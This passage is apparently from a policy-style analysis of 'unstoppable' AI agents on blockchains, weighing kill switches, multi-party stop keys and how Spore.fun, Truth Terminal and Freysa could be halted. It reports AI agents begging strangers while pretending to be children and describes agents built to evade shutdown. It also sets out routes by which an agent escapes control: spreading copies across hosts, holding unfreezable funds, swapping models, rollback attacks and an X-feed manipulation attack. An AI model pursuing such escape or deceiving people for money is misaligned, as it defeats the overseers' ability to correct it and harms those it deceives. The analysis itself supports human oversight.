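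The idea that machines don't trick people is the weakest of the reasons given. Hu and colleagues list deception, bias and invented facts among the known faults of language models. An enclave prevents people from changing an agent's code or copying its keys, but it doesn't control what the agent reads. One interviewee described an attack on an agent on Spore.fun that didn't require breaking into the hardware. Adversaries flooded the agent's X feed with messages about a token until it acted as if it owned that token. An agent's maker might want to intervene in such a case, to erase the false memory or at least to stop the agent before it spends anything.

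Hu and colleagues argue that this creates a dilemma. If an agent has a kill switch, someone is still in charge, which defeats the purpose of the design. If it has none, people no longer need to trust a person, but they have to rely on a model that may be wrong or that outsiders may have manipulated.

Some of the study's own material suggests that several parties can share control of a switch. The dilemma omits this option because its first half assumes that a switch puts one party in charge. An interviewee who builds enclave infrastructure said that a single key, several keys together, or the votes of a blockchain community could govern an agent's updates and execution. Another described a group whose members jointly sign upgrades to an agent or freeze the agent if necessary. In their conclusion, Hu and colleagues also call for "revocable constitutional safeguards" that would preserve the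 agent's independence.

### Altering, spending and halting

The builders' main argument is that strangers need proof that the maker cannot interfere with the agent, so nobody may have the power to stop it. But "interfere" covers three different powers: altering the agent (changing its code, memory or instructions, or writing in its name), spending its money, and halting its operation. The power to halt an agent need not include the power to alter it or spend its money.

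Nearly all the abuses that builders mention involve altering an agent or spending its assets, as when a developer impersonates it or dumps its tokens. TEE_HEE showed that makers can give up both powers and still be able to shut an agent down, since for the first week its makers could do nothing to it except unplug it. The attestation described the code, so it would have been just as valid if the makers had also installed a separate off switch.

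Engineers already separate the powers in other ways. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), a survey, describes a service called Turnkey that keeps signing keys in an enclave of its own. The agent never holds a key and has to request a signature for every payment. Whoever sets the rules for signatures can stop the agent's spending without changing its code, though the agent could go on talking. The survey counts this control as part of a kill switch for such agents.

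*AESP* (Wang, 2026) puts a similar barrier in front of an agent's wallet. Each payment must pass eight checks, including checks on its size, its recipient and the agent's remaining budget. Any payment that fails goes to the owner for approval, and the owner can freeze the agent at any time. Wang wants agents to be "economically capable but never economically sovereign". This protects owners from their agents but does much less for strangers who distrust the owner, because the owner sets the limits and can change them.

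Grigor and colleagues come closest to giving builders the proof they want without making the agent unstoppable. They assume that the host, meaning whoever runs the machine, may swap the model or forge its replies. In one of their methods, an outside notary helps run the encrypted connection between the host and the model company. Neither the host nor the notary can complete the connection alone, and the notary never sees the text. Afterwards, the notary signs a sealed record of the exchange, so the host can prove that a reply came from the model company's server and that nobody edited it. The team used such proofs in a trading agent. Requests with proofs usually took less than three times as long as requests without them.

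A host in this system can still switch the agent off. Grigor and colleagues say they do not guarantee that the agent keeps running, only that any output that arrives is genuine. So strangers can have proof that nobody has forged the agent's decisions, even though the host can stop it.

Their paper also contains the best argument on the builders' side. A host who can hold back outputs can steer an agent without forging anything. Suppose an agent makes ten trading decisions and the host releases only the seven that suit it. Each of the seven carries a valid proof, but the agent's clients get a portfolio that the host has partly chosen. The host could also delay each decision and trade ahead of it, since it sees the decision first. Grigor and colleagues regard protection against this kind of covert influence as a stronger goal, which their system does not reach.

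Halting an agent can hurt people in other ways. If the only copy of a wallet's key is inside the enclave, stopping the agent for good may lock up everybody's money. Someone who has bet against the agent's token could profit by stopping it, and someone could also threaten to stop it and demand payment. Builders are right that a secret switch that one person can use at will is dangerous, even if it can only halt the agent.

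But the danger comes from secrecy and discretion. A stop is much harder to use for steering if it ends the whole run in public and everyone knows its effect beforehand. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a paper on payments between agents, recommends settling in advance who can pause an agent, revoke its authority, dispute its actions or put them right. It treats these as questions about recourse, separate from what the agent can do. A maker could publish the answers and have the hardware attest to the code that enforces them.

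Such a maker would still be making a conditional commitment to let the agent run untouched unless certain things happen. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* describes conditional commitments as much more powerful than unconditional ones, because they allow the exact promises on which cooperation may depend. Hu and Rong likewise reject treating every means of intervention as a weakness, calling this a design choice and "not a technical necessity".

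### Stops that a maker can publish

The simplest published way to stop such an agent is a timer, such as the one that released the credentials to TEE_HEE's account after seven days. Because the rule was in the published code, followers knew in advance when the proof would lose most of its value. But the timer was a poor off switch. It did nothing during the first week, and then it gave the makers back the power to write in the agent's name, which followers had most reason to fear.

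An agent could instead have an expiry date, after which it shuts down. Nobody has to hold an off switch, so there is nobody to bribe, but an expiry date ends good agents along with bad ones and can't respond to an emergency. A rule that shuts the agent down under certain conditions responds better, provided they are the right conditions. Spore.fun's builders added a rule that depends on the market value of an agent's token, which would not shut down an agent making money by fraud.

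Polygon, a blockchain network, publishes a different kind of timer for users who need to recover a wallet. The user names a recipient, and the system queues a fixed transfer to that address. The transfer can't go through for at least 30 days, during which the request is public and the system emails warnings, so nobody can steal the funds quietly. Thirty days would be far too long to wait for a misbehaving agent to stop, but a designer could make the halt immediate and require a long public delay before anyone receives the agent's money or accounts. The person who halted the agent would then have little to gain quickly from doing so.

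Under ERC-8181, an agent's account owns the token that controls the account, so no outside owner can sell the agent or take it over. The maker also names a nominee who can recover the agent. According to *The Agent That Owns Itself* (Antoine, 2026), the agent regularly submits a proof that it is alive, and the nominee can act only if these proofs stop for longer than a set time. Antoine presents this as the answer to an agent that goes rogue and starts burning its tokens, but a rogue agent in good working order would keep sending the proofs, so the nominee could not act.

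Cyan and Ruderman describe recovery as a way to keep the agent running when infrastructure fails, and they don't claim it can stop a misbehaving agent. Antoine lists six permissions in the standard, including one for transferring assets and one for appointing the programs that act for the agent, but none that only halts it. Whoever controls those appointments could cut the agent off from its account but could also take it over, so the powers to halt, alter and spend are still combined. The proposal recommends an enclave but doesn't require one, and it leaves open whether recovery should involve several key-holders or a community vote.

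The same mechanism could work in reverse. Instead of the agent proving that it is alive, a group of people would have to renew its permission to run, say once a week, or it would shut down. This would also help with a problem that Hu and Fangting raise, that nothing on a blockchain changes when an agent's owner dies. Under a renewal rule, the agent would stop within a week or so unless enough other people kept renewing its permission.

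Renewals and stop orders both raise the question of who gives them. Under threshold control, an action such as stopping an agent needs the consent of at least *k* of *n* named parties. IPTF, which publishes design patterns for Ethereum, describes a version for people who lose access to an account. A set number of guardians must agree before control of the account transfers, and a waiting period gives someone time to cancel. IPTF advises setting the required number high enough to withstand whatever collusion the user expects.

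An agent in an enclave could use the same idea. Suppose seven holders each have a key, and the agent's published code contains their public keys and a threshold of four signatures. Before each round of work, the program checks a blockchain and shuts down if it finds a stop order with at least four valid signatures. It also shuts down if it can't get a recent copy of the blockchain, since otherwise the machine's owner could keep it running by blocking the connection. A stranger who checks the attestation can confirm that any four holders, but no fewer, can stop the agent, and that even all seven can't post in its name or spend its money.

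Such an agent would still count as unstoppable, since no single person or organisation could halt it. A builder could therefore meet the definition in full and still leave people a way to stop the agent.

### What seven holders can do that one cannot

A holder can fail in two ways, by stopping the agent when they shouldn't or by not stopping it when they should. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each holder makes each error with probability 0.1, and that the holders act independently. A 4-of-7 group stops the agent wrongly only if at least four of its members do wrong at once. The chance of exactly four is

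35 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9³ ≈ 0.00255,

where 35 is the number of ways to choose four people out of seven. Five, six or seven wrongdoers add about 0.00018, for a total of 0.27 per cent. The group fails to stop the agent when needed only if at least four members fail to sign, which has the same probability. Other thresholds reduce one error at the expense of the other:

| Consents needed | Chance of a wrongful stop | Chance of no stop when one is needed |
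|---|---|---|
| A single holder | 10% | 10% |
| 1 of 7 | 52% | 0.00001% |
| 3 of 7 | 2.6% | 0.018% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.018% | 2.6% |
| 7 of 7 | 0.00001% | 52% |

If any one of seven people can shut the agent down, adding people makes abuse far more likely, because it takes only one corrupt or careless person to end the run. Builders who imagine an off switch this way are right to dislike it. Requiring all seven to agree almost rules out abuse, but one absent or bribed member can then block a shutdown. Requiring a majority avoids both problems.

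This changes how much a switch is worth. In the earlier example, an action gains 10 with probability 0.95 and otherwise does harm. A switch held by one person with these error rates is worth having only if the harm exceeds about 21. If a 4-of-7 group holds it, that threshold falls to about 0.5. So even for an agent that could do only mild damage, a group like this would usually be better than no switch, provided that it can act in time, but getting four signatures may take hours and an agent can empty a wallet in seconds.

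The result also depends heavily on the holders' risks of abuse being independent. Suppose that half of each holder's 10 per cent risk comes from a cause that affects all seven at once, such as a flaw in shared wallet software or a court order that binds them all. The group's risk of a wrongful stop is then about 5 per cent, some 18 times the figure in the table. Adding more holders of the same kind would hardly lower it, because the threshold reduces only the risk they do not share.

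Collusion has a similar effect. If three of the seven always act together, for example because they have the same employer, the chance of each error rises to about 3.4 per cent. If four always act together, the other three make no difference, and the chance of each error is 10 per cent, as with one person. A maker who secretly owns three of the keys and wants to abuse the switch needs only one of the other four holders to go along, and the chance that at least one will is about 34 per cent.

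### The builders' rejoinder

Builders can answer that this only moves the problem, since people can bribe, trick or threaten a group too. For account recovery, IPTF expects attacks that deceive the guardians to become the dominant risk. If a stop requires signatures from *k* of *n* holders, an attacker needs *k* corrupt holders to force one and *n* − *k* + 1 to block one. In a 4-of-7 group, both numbers are four. An agent with its own money could itself block a stop by paying four holders not to sign.

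Hu and Fangting developed an imaginary standard for inheriting agents through a game in which one side designed rules and the other attacked them. Language models helped play both sides. At one stage, people who certify deaths can pass an agent on to its owner's heir, and the attackers bribe them to declare a living owner dead. The designers respond with a larger group of certifiers who have money at stake, a period in which the supposedly dead owner can object, and a delay before any transfer. These fixes work in the story, but each brings back the kind of trusted institution that blockchains were supposed to replace.

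In the last attack, the agent hires people to pass identity checks on its behalf and so becomes its own heir. An agent could try to fill the seats of a stop group in the same way. This thought experiment shows that such attacks are conceivable, but not that they would be cheap or common.

The rejoinder is more awkward when it concerns the maker. Attestation can prove that four signatures will stop the agent, but it can't prove that the seven keys belong to seven people. The maker might hold four of them, and strangers would then have to rely on a promise that nobody can check, which is the problem the builders set out to solve. The maker can reduce the doubt by choosing well-known holders who confirm their keys in public, such as a university, an auditor and a rival company, preferably in different countries. Strangers would then have to trust institutions again, but they wouldn't depend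 on any single one.

Still, most of the harm a corrupt group could do depends on what its keys allow. If they can only halt the agent, a maker who secretly holds four of them can't post a fake message or take a deposit. Deposits could also be safe after a stop, if the published rules return them to depositors. The group could still end a service that people value, but whoever supplies the agent's electricity or model may already be able to do that. Builders also rely on groups themselves, since they trust that a blockchain's operators will not combine to rewrite it and that the chip's manufacturer has not kept a way in. Their objection to seven holders is therefore partly about the small size of the group.

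The rejoinder is strongest when one powerful party wants an agent stopped for bad reasons and can reach nearly everyone who might hold a key. A government that objects to an agent publishing banned news could pressure all the holders within its borders, and perhaps some abroad. Spreading the holders across several countries makes this harder but not impossible. If the agent can do little except publish, a builder can reasonably decide that having no switch is safer than having a shared one. That reasoning does not apply to an agent that manages other people's savings, where a mistake by the model could cost more than a wrongful stop.

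## Whether agents called unstoppable can in fact be stopped

The owner of a machine can turn off an agent running in an enclave on it, as TEE_HEE's makers could by pulling a plug. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a multi-university research group, credits enclaves with confidentiality (outsiders cannot read a system's data) and integrity (they cannot tamper with its work). It describes availability (the system keeps running) as a strength of blockchains.

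Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, though some other blockchains have failed repeatedly. But data on a blockchain is public by default, so a program running there can't hide a private key, and repeating a language model's work on thousands of machines would be very expensive. A cloud developer interviewed by Hu and colleagues said that AI agents cannot run on a blockchain and that an enclave is the only workable option. An agent may therefore keep its money on a ledger that nobody can shut down but still depend on a machine that someone can switch off.

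Besides switching the machine off, its operator can carry out what Allen and colleagues describe as a rollback attack, interrupting an enclave and restarting it from an earlier checkpoint. This erases whatever the agent has stored since then, and the operator can then give it different inputs. For example, an operator who dislikes a trading agent's decision could restart the agent from a minute earlier and try to get a different one. Designers can guard against this by having enclaves on several machines keep a shared record of the agent's latest state. Some use a blockchain for this, but the survey cites research that found such designs are often flawed and can be slow when done correctly.

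To escape its hosts' control, an agent needs copies on many machines with different owners, money to pay for them, and a model that no provider can withdraw. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each host has a 20 per cent chance of dropping the agent in a given month, and the company supplying its model has a 5 per cent chance of banning it. With one host, the agent has a 24 per cent chance of being stopped that month. With five independent hosts, the chance that all of them drop it is only 0.03 per cent, but the model supplier could still ban it, so its overall chance of being stopped is about 5 per cent. At that rate, it has a 46 per cent chance of being stopped within a year, and adding more hosts would hardly change this.

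Most existing agents are not close to meeting these conditions, according to people who build them. A developer at a game studio told Hu and colleagues that if all of an agent's logic were in blockchain programs, it would be hard to stop without pausing the whole network. But most agents today, the developer said, collapse when someone cuts off their data feeds or access to outside services. A manager at a finance company similarly said that the models and the logic linking their steps are not on the blockchain, and that the agents talk to people on centralised platforms.

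Stopping an agent for good is harder. The cloud developer said it is very difficult to prove that an agent has shut down permanently, since someone may have a saved copy. Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has done. The creator of a social app said that agents there had published posts that broke the community's norms and that nobody could delete.

### The dispute over Spore.fun

Spore.fun is the best test of whether such an agent can escape its makers, because Hu and Rong (2026) describe its design as close to maximally sovereign. Marvin Tong and a team from Phala Network, a marketplace for computing in enclaves, launched it on 25 December 2024. Each agent issues its own token on the Solana blockchain, creates its own X login inside an enclave, and rents computing power with money from its token. If the token's total market value reaches $500,000, the agent creates offspring, which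 inherit its settings with random changes. If the token doesn't reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent self-destructs and its remaining money goes to a common treasury.

Published accounts disagree about whether developers can stop an agent. In 2026, Hu and Rong wrote that once an agent is running, even its original developers cannot terminate it or access its private keys. But a developer interviewed for a 2025 study by Hu and colleagues said the team had added a kill switch to Spore.fun. If an agent's market value falls for two weeks, the server stops running it.

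The fullest evidence comes from *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025), a case study of Spore.fun. Between January and April 2025, Hu and Rong collected 17,214 posts by the original agent. They also traced the agents' tokens on the blockchain and interviewed two of the core developers for an hour each. They describe both an automatic stop, the 14-day rule, and a kill switch that lets the developers "terminate any agent at will".

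The case study is probably right, at least about early 2025, because it draws on interviews with the people who built the system. The 2026 paper, by the same two researchers, gives Spore.fun only one paragraph, as an illustration. The developers could have removed their switch after the case study, but the later paper doesn't mention their doing so. Its claim about private keys is consistent with everything else known about the project, but its claim about termination apparently isn't.

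According to the case study, missing the $500,000 target triggers the automatic stop, but the interviewee said that two weeks of decline triggers it. The case study doesn't explain how the developers' switch works or report that they ever used it. They may hardly have needed a special mechanism, though, because Spore.fun's makers were largely the same organisation as its host, Phala, which states that the agents run on its own servers.

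The developers also intervened despite the project's rule that only AI may create AI. Traders known as snipers watched for new agents and bought up their tokens the moment they went on sale, which wiped out one generation. The developers responded with a patch that spread an agent's money over seven trial launches. A later patch kept the token's address secret until the buying looked normal, and abandoned any launch that looked suspicious. Without this help, the line of agents might have ended much sooner.

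Even so, none of the original agent's 13 descendants, which spanned four generations, was still alive by May 2025. The original agent survived, with a token worth $1.1 million and $114,072 in its wallet. Hu and Rong blame outside pressures for the end of the project's growth. The Grid's *Spore*, an undated directory entry, lists the project as active, but this doesn't show that any agent is still running.

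If the case study is right, Spore.fun's developers could stop an agent but couldn't take its keys, so the power to stop it didn't include the power to spend its money. But a single team could stop an agent at will, which is the arrangement that builders of unstoppable agents distrust. Anyone who bought a token believing that no human could shut the agent down was mistaken.

### Truth Terminal and Freysa

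Truth Terminal, the chatbot on X, depended even more on its maker, Andy Ayrey. According to *Truth Terminal*, a forum post reconstructing the chatbot's history, Ayrey made it by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on about 500 bizarre AI conversations and a paper about them. Llama is an open-weight model, so no provider could withdraw it.

Ayrey controlled the money, however. Hu and colleagues introduce Truth Terminal as an agent that manages its own wallet, but IQ.wiki quotes Ayrey saying that he managed the wallet and would transfer it to a legal entity. Jakobson reports in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future* that he also sold one of the agent's token holdings privately, on condition that the tokens be "held responsibly". The Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* describes Truth Terminal's freedom to post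 on X as "limited autonomy". Ayrey could presumably have stopped the agent at any time by shutting down the model or refusing to pass on its posts, and X could have suspended its account.

Since then, Ayrey has moved towards more formal human oversight. Hu and colleagues report that he considered a charitable trust to hold the AI's assets, with a board of trustees to guide the AI's development. Telegrafi's profile of the project, *A guy who made millions from cryptocurrencies is now trying to become*, reports that by late 2025 he was building a non-profit foundation around the AI. Ayrey asks the bot what it wants and tries to bring that about, and he intends the foundation to provide a safe and accountable framework until governments grant AI legal rights. If trustees take over, they will share a power that Ayrey has had alone.

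Freysa was a narrower experiment, in which people tried to persuade an AI agent to release a pool of prize money. Hu and Rong's 2026 paper limits the agent's sovereignty to this pool and describes its decisions about the money as binding, because people could override them only by persuading the agent. That does not mean people could not stop the agent. If someone had switched off the server or cut off the model, Freysa would have made no more decisions, and the money might have stayed where it was. Hu and Rong do not say who controlled the server or the model, so their account does not show that Freysa was hard to halt.

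An agent like this also gives strangers an unusual kind of control. Freysa's makers had agreed not to overrule it, but anyone with a good enough argument could change what it did with the money.

| Means of stopping | Spore.fun agents | Truth Terminal | Freysa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker stops it | Yes, according to the 2025 case study | Almost certainly, since Ayrey ran the project | Unclear; the makers could not override decisions about the prize |
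| Host turns off the machine | Yes, on Phala's servers | Yes | Would end its decisions, but who hosted it is unclear |
| Provider withdraws the model | Unclear; the model ran on Phala's network | No, because the model is open-weight | Unclear |
| X suspends the account | Would cut off its main audience | Would cut off its main audience | Would not by itself affect the prize pool |
| Money runs out | Yes, and a falling token can trigger a stop sooner | Only if Ayrey and other supporters stopped paying | Unclear |

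X has considerable power over agents that need an audience. In the case study, Hu and Rong note that X limits each account to 2,400 posts a day and requires a verified phone number from accounts that use its developer interface. In April 2025 it also banned inauthentic accounts and behaviour. Suspending an agent's account wouldn't stop the program itself, but an agent that depends on attention to sell its token might then run out of money.

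### What a wallet adds

Allen and colleagues define "Unstoppable Autonomous Agents" as autonomous agents that cannot be shut down. Such agents may also have a cryptocurrency wallet, social media accounts and other tools, but the definition doesn't require them. Someone might deploy one on purpose, perhaps maliciously, or an ordinary service agent might become one by escaping the environment meant to contain it and copying itself.

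This definition covers escaped agents that nobody designed to be unstoppable. It also requires that an agent actually cannot be shut down, whereas the usual label describes what an agent's makers aim for. But Allen and colleagues go on to ask how people could reliably detect and shut down such agents when no single party can intervene. That question makes sense only if shutdown is possible, so "cannot" presumably means that no one party can do it alone. Spore.fun's agents in early 2025 and Truth Terminal do not qualify even in this weaker sense.

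One misconception the survey lists about AI and blockchains is that a wallet makes an agent autonomous because the agent can then earn, spend and survive by itself. Like Hu and Rong, Allen and colleagues distinguish an agent's ability to act on its own judgement from its resistance to shutdown, and they argue that a wallet provides neither. It only lets the agent make payments without a person approving each one. An agent could do the same through an ordinary bank, if the bank allowed it.

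Builders could fairly reply that nobody relies on a wallet alone. An agent that runs in enclaves on many machines has to pay for them, and a bank can close its account. Allen and colleagues concede that blockchain payments can be neutral and hard to censor. A wallet helps an agent that has already escaped its other dependencies, but it doesn't remove those dependencies.

It may also be possible to cut off an agent's money. According to the survey, the new systems for payments by agents mostly use stablecoins, which are tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar. Circle and Tether, which issue two of the main stablecoins, can freeze tokens and do so when sanctions require it. An agent can avoid this risk by holding ether or another token that nobody can freeze, but its savings will then rise and fall with the market, and if the price halves, they will pay for only half as much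 running time.

Qu and colleagues also treat economically independent agents as something today's agents may develop into, with technical problems still to solve.

### Cutting off the money

If an agent earns the money it runs on, people may be able to stop it by not paying it. Hu and Rong (2026) point out that even agents nobody can switch off depend on token markets for funding and on hardware owners for computing. Customers can leave, and traders can sell the agent's token. Hu and Fangting describe a kind of quarantine that would not require access to the enclave the agent runs in. Websites would remove the agent from their listings, stablecoin issuers would freeze its money, and services that supply outside data would refuse to deal with it.

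But an agent with savings can keep running for years after its income stops. Suppose the original Spore.fun agent paid an invented figure of $1,000 a month for computing. The $114,072 in its wallet would last nine and a half years if the money kept its value. Running five copies on five machines would help protect the agent from its hosts, but it would use up the money in just under two years.

Starvation also selects for agents that make money, even by fraud, as Spore.fun's market-value rule does. It might encourage bad behaviour in agents that are short of funds. In September 2026, *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that AI agents were begging strangers for $20 and saying that they would be shut down without it, and that some pretended to be children. If begging brings in money, agents that beg will run for longer, whether or not they fear being shut down.

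A more basic problem is that running out of money doesn't necessarily stop an agent for good. Hu and Fangting argue that an agent on a blockchain never dies but only goes bankrupt. It freezes when it can't pay for its next transaction, and anyone can revive it by sending it money, even decades later. That could be a supporter, an investor who wants the agent's token to recover, or someone who hopes to use the agent for a new purpose. The agent therefore stays bankrupt only as long as nobody in the world chooses to fund it.

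That argument is strongest for a program stored entirely on a blockchain, which remains there as long as the chain runs. To come back, an agent in an enclave needs money, a surviving copy of its program and memory, a suitable machine, and its keys. If the only copy of a key was on a server that the owner has scrapped, a donation to the agent's wallet would be lost. The agent also needs a model that still exists, which is less of a problem if many people have kept copies of an open-weight one. Spreading copies of an agent to make it hard to kill also makes it easier to revive.

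Spore.fun's automatic rule was more final than bankruptcy, because an agent that failed destroyed itself and gave up its remaining money. But supporters could save an agent before the deadline by buying its token to push up the price. A rule based on market value therefore leaves the decision to whoever will spend the most.

### Overriding an agent together

When no single party can stop a program, many parties may still be able to stop it together. The best-known example is The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. In June 2016 an attacker used a flaw in its code to drain a large part of its money. The program was working as written, and nobody had the authority to reverse the transfer.

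Ethereum's community instead changed the network's software. A blockchain is the record that its participants' computers accept, so participants can change the record if enough of them install new software. In July 2016, most of them adopted a version that moved the drained money to a program that let investors withdraw it. Developers call such a change a hard fork, because computers running the old rules reject it and the chain can split in two. Some participants refused the change and continued the original chain, now called Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the money.

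Hu and Fangting cite this case to show how hard it is to stop one rogue program, since it took a contested change to the entire network. It also shows that "unstoppable" software on a blockchain depends on people continuing to agree. Both lessons are right, but the second applies only when enough people care. The DAO held a great deal of money belonging to many of Ethereum's own users, so they had a strong reason to act. They would be very unlikely to split the network to stop an agent holding $114,072.

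A fork would also do less to an AI agent than it did to The DAO. It could take away the agent's money on one blockchain, but it could not turn off the machines that run its model or delete its memory. If the agent had money on several chains, each chain's community would have to act separately. The 2016 fork took about a month to organise, and in that time an agent could move its money many times. A fork is therefore of little use as an everyday off switch, though it remains a last resort against an agent that has become rich and notorious.

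A small group can sometimes stop an agent more quickly than the whole network can. If an agent runs on five hosts, their owners could agree to drop it without consulting anyone else. But an enclave hides from the owners that they are hosting the agent, so someone would have to trace it to their machines and persuade all five to act before it found new hosts.

### What a failed attempt changes

The objection to unstoppable agents assumes that their design permanently removes people's ability to stop them. That isn't true of Spore.fun's agents as they were in early 2025 or of Truth Terminal, and nobody has shown it to be true of Freysa. The danger from these agents was lower because someone could have intervened if they had started to do serious harm.

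Whether an agent is stopped in practice depends on who can intervene and what they know. Ayrey could read Truth Terminal's posts and decide whether to keep it running. A host who rents out a sealed machine can turn it off but may not know that the agent inside is defrauding people. X can see what an agent posts but not what it does with its wallet. An agent with several possible off switches may still run for a long time because nobody who controls one is watching it or thinks stopping it is their job.

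A claim that an agent is unstoppable can do harm even when it is false. Victims may not ask for a shutdown they believe is impossible, and a developer may use the claim to avoid blame. One developer whom Hu and colleagues interviewed instead accepted responsibility. Someone else had launched the coin linked to the team's agent, but the developer said that "we control its liveliness" and that the team therefore remained legally responsible for whatever the agent did.

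Falsely claiming that an agent can't be stopped also weakens its builders' own case. If they keep a secret switch, strangers have no proof that nobody can interfere with the agent, and they lack the protection of a publicly disclosed way to stop it.

The objection is partly about what builders are trying to do, and the failure of these attempts does not answer that part. A builder who tries to remove every off switch but overlooks one has still tried to prevent correction, and may find that switch next time. In their case study, Hu and Rong write that true self-sovereignty will remain provisional until dependencies such as social platforms and the developers' switch are themselves decentralised. A builder who wants to remove the remaining dependencies could spread the agent over more hosts, choose an open-weight model, avoid stablecoins, and stop relying on X.

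Some builders who call their agents unstoppable don't want to remove every off switch. Spore.fun's developers deliberately added a kill switch, and Ayrey has been looking for trustees. The corrigibility objection applies fully to builders who would remove the last switch if they could. Builders who advertise an agent as unstoppable while keeping a switch are open to a different complaint, that they are misleading the people who rely on the agent.

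## The reply that today's agents are too weak to matter

A builder can accept the corrigibility objection and still say that it applies only to agents nobody has built yet. The agents released so far mostly post messages and trade tokens, and those on Spore.fun needed their developers' help even to launch a token. On this view, an agent that nobody can stop is little cause for alarm, since it can't do much and will soon stop running on its own.

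### What holds a weak agent back

An agent can do only as much harm as its skill, money and access allow. One with a few hundred dollars and a single social media account can lose the money and annoy its followers. If that is the worst it can do, an off switch would prevent little harm.

Running costs also limit how far an agent can spread. An ordinary computer virus costs its maker almost nothing per copy, whereas every running copy of an AI agent needs computing power that somebody has to pay for. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, regards this cost as the only limit on replication that comes from the technology itself, and thinks people would have to devise and enforce most of the others. He also expects agents to compete for online piecework until it pays barely enough to keep them running. Ball thinks agents beyond human control are coming and could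 do great harm, but he concedes that operating independently may not be profitable, in which case there would be few of them.

The best models are large enough to make this limit real. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Even if each parameter takes only half a byte, the model needs 1.5 terabytes of memory, about as much as a hundred ordinary laptops combined. An agent that relies on it must rent data-centre hardware or buy the model's output from a company that has such hardware.

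Buying the output can be cheap, though. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists Moonshot's prices as $2 per million word fragments read by the model and $10 per million written. Suppose an agent posts every half hour, as TEE_HEE did, reading 10,000 fragments and writing 1,000 each time. Its model would cost about $43 a month. If it instead sent a request every ten seconds, reading 50,000 fragments and still writing 1,000, the model would cost about $28,500 a month. So running costs limit a busy agent, but one that mostly waits and occasionally posts could run for years on a modest donation.

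An agent that supports itself has to earn at least as much as it spends. Qu and colleagues list five costs: model calls, other tools, rented machines, blockchain fees, and failed attempts. They mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a model whose maker puts its running cost at roughly a dollar an hour. Running that model nonstop for a week would cost about $168, leaving about $32 of the agent's earnings for the other costs. That margin looks thin, though the comparison is only a rough guide because the two figures come from different systems.

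In April 2026, Qu and colleagues found little evidence that agents could support themselves for long. In one benchmark of freelance projects, even leading agents succeeded only 2.5 per cent of the time. That score dates from 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since, but the researchers also describe two problems that they don't expect larger models alone to solve. Small early mistakes build up over a long job, and an agent that changes its own methods may break something that used to work.

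Perhaps the reply's most persuasive point is that people can learn from weak agents. TEE_HEE showed how a maker could hand over an account so that strangers could verify the handover. Spore.fun showed that traders would move quickly to profit from new agents and that most lines of agents would die out, at the cost of some money lost on tokens. If people will eventually have to live with such agents, it is better to learn these things while a failed experiment costs thousands of dollars rather than billions.

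Few people have defended unstoppable agents at length on these grounds. Qu and colleagues raise the economic version as an objection to their own paper and grant that it is "valid near-term". Other sceptics have disputed particular warnings about AI. In October 2026, two Anthropic researchers warned that small models might soon copy themselves between household devices. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system project, replied that their experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency, and that the researchers had engineered the set-up to succeed. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv raised similar objections. If Kurtzer and Shwartz-Ziv are right about the evidence, builders have more time than the warning suggests, though neither was defending agents without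 off switches.

### A model that can be replaced

The reply works only if an agent that is weak at release stays weak for as long as it runs. Most ordinary programs don't become more capable while running, but an AI agent's skill comes mainly from its language model, which is often a separate part that someone can replace while the rest of the agent keeps running.

An agent that reaches its model through an outside service could switch to a stronger model by changing a few settings, and would keep its wallet, followers and memory. TEE_HEE, for example, reached its model through OpenRouter, outside the enclave. Most model services share the interface OpenAI established. Willison tried Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day it came out, using a command that works with any service that has this interface. The only settings he had to supply were the service's address, an access key and the model's name.

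An agent's model can change even if its maker has no access. The agent can switch models itself if its program allows it, or a supplier can put a newer model behind the old name without touching the enclave. The attestation would look the same afterwards because it covers only what is inside the enclave. A stranger who checked TEE_HEE's code in 2024 could therefore have confirmed who controlled the account, but not how capable the agent would be a year later.

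A builder who wants to avoid depending on a supplier will choose an open-weight model, which gives up less capability than one might expect. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each major open-weight model's score on an index of benchmarks and looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model scored 368.

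The gap was 64 days when Kimi's parameters became public on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Other measures are somewhat larger. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025.

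By these measures, an agent with an open-weight model is a few months behind one with the best closed model. That delay matters a lot to someone defending a network this winter, but hardly at all to someone deciding whether to release an agent that may run for ten years, because the agent could draw on ten years of further progress. These figures are for the strongest open-weight models, which need a lot of hardware, so an agent running on cheap machines would be further behind.

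A builder could prevent such upgrades by sealing one open-weight model inside the enclave and including its fingerprint in the attestation. The agent's basic skill would then be more or less fixed, and the premise would hold in that respect. But few builders who want an agent to last have reason to do this. Websites change, other people's agents improve, and ways of making money stop working. In Qu and colleagues' scheme, only an agent that can revise its own tools and methods reaches the highest level of independence, because it has to survive such changes. An agent that cannot adapt will probably fail sooner, so the agents still running after several years are likely to be those that adapted.

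### Money, followers and copies

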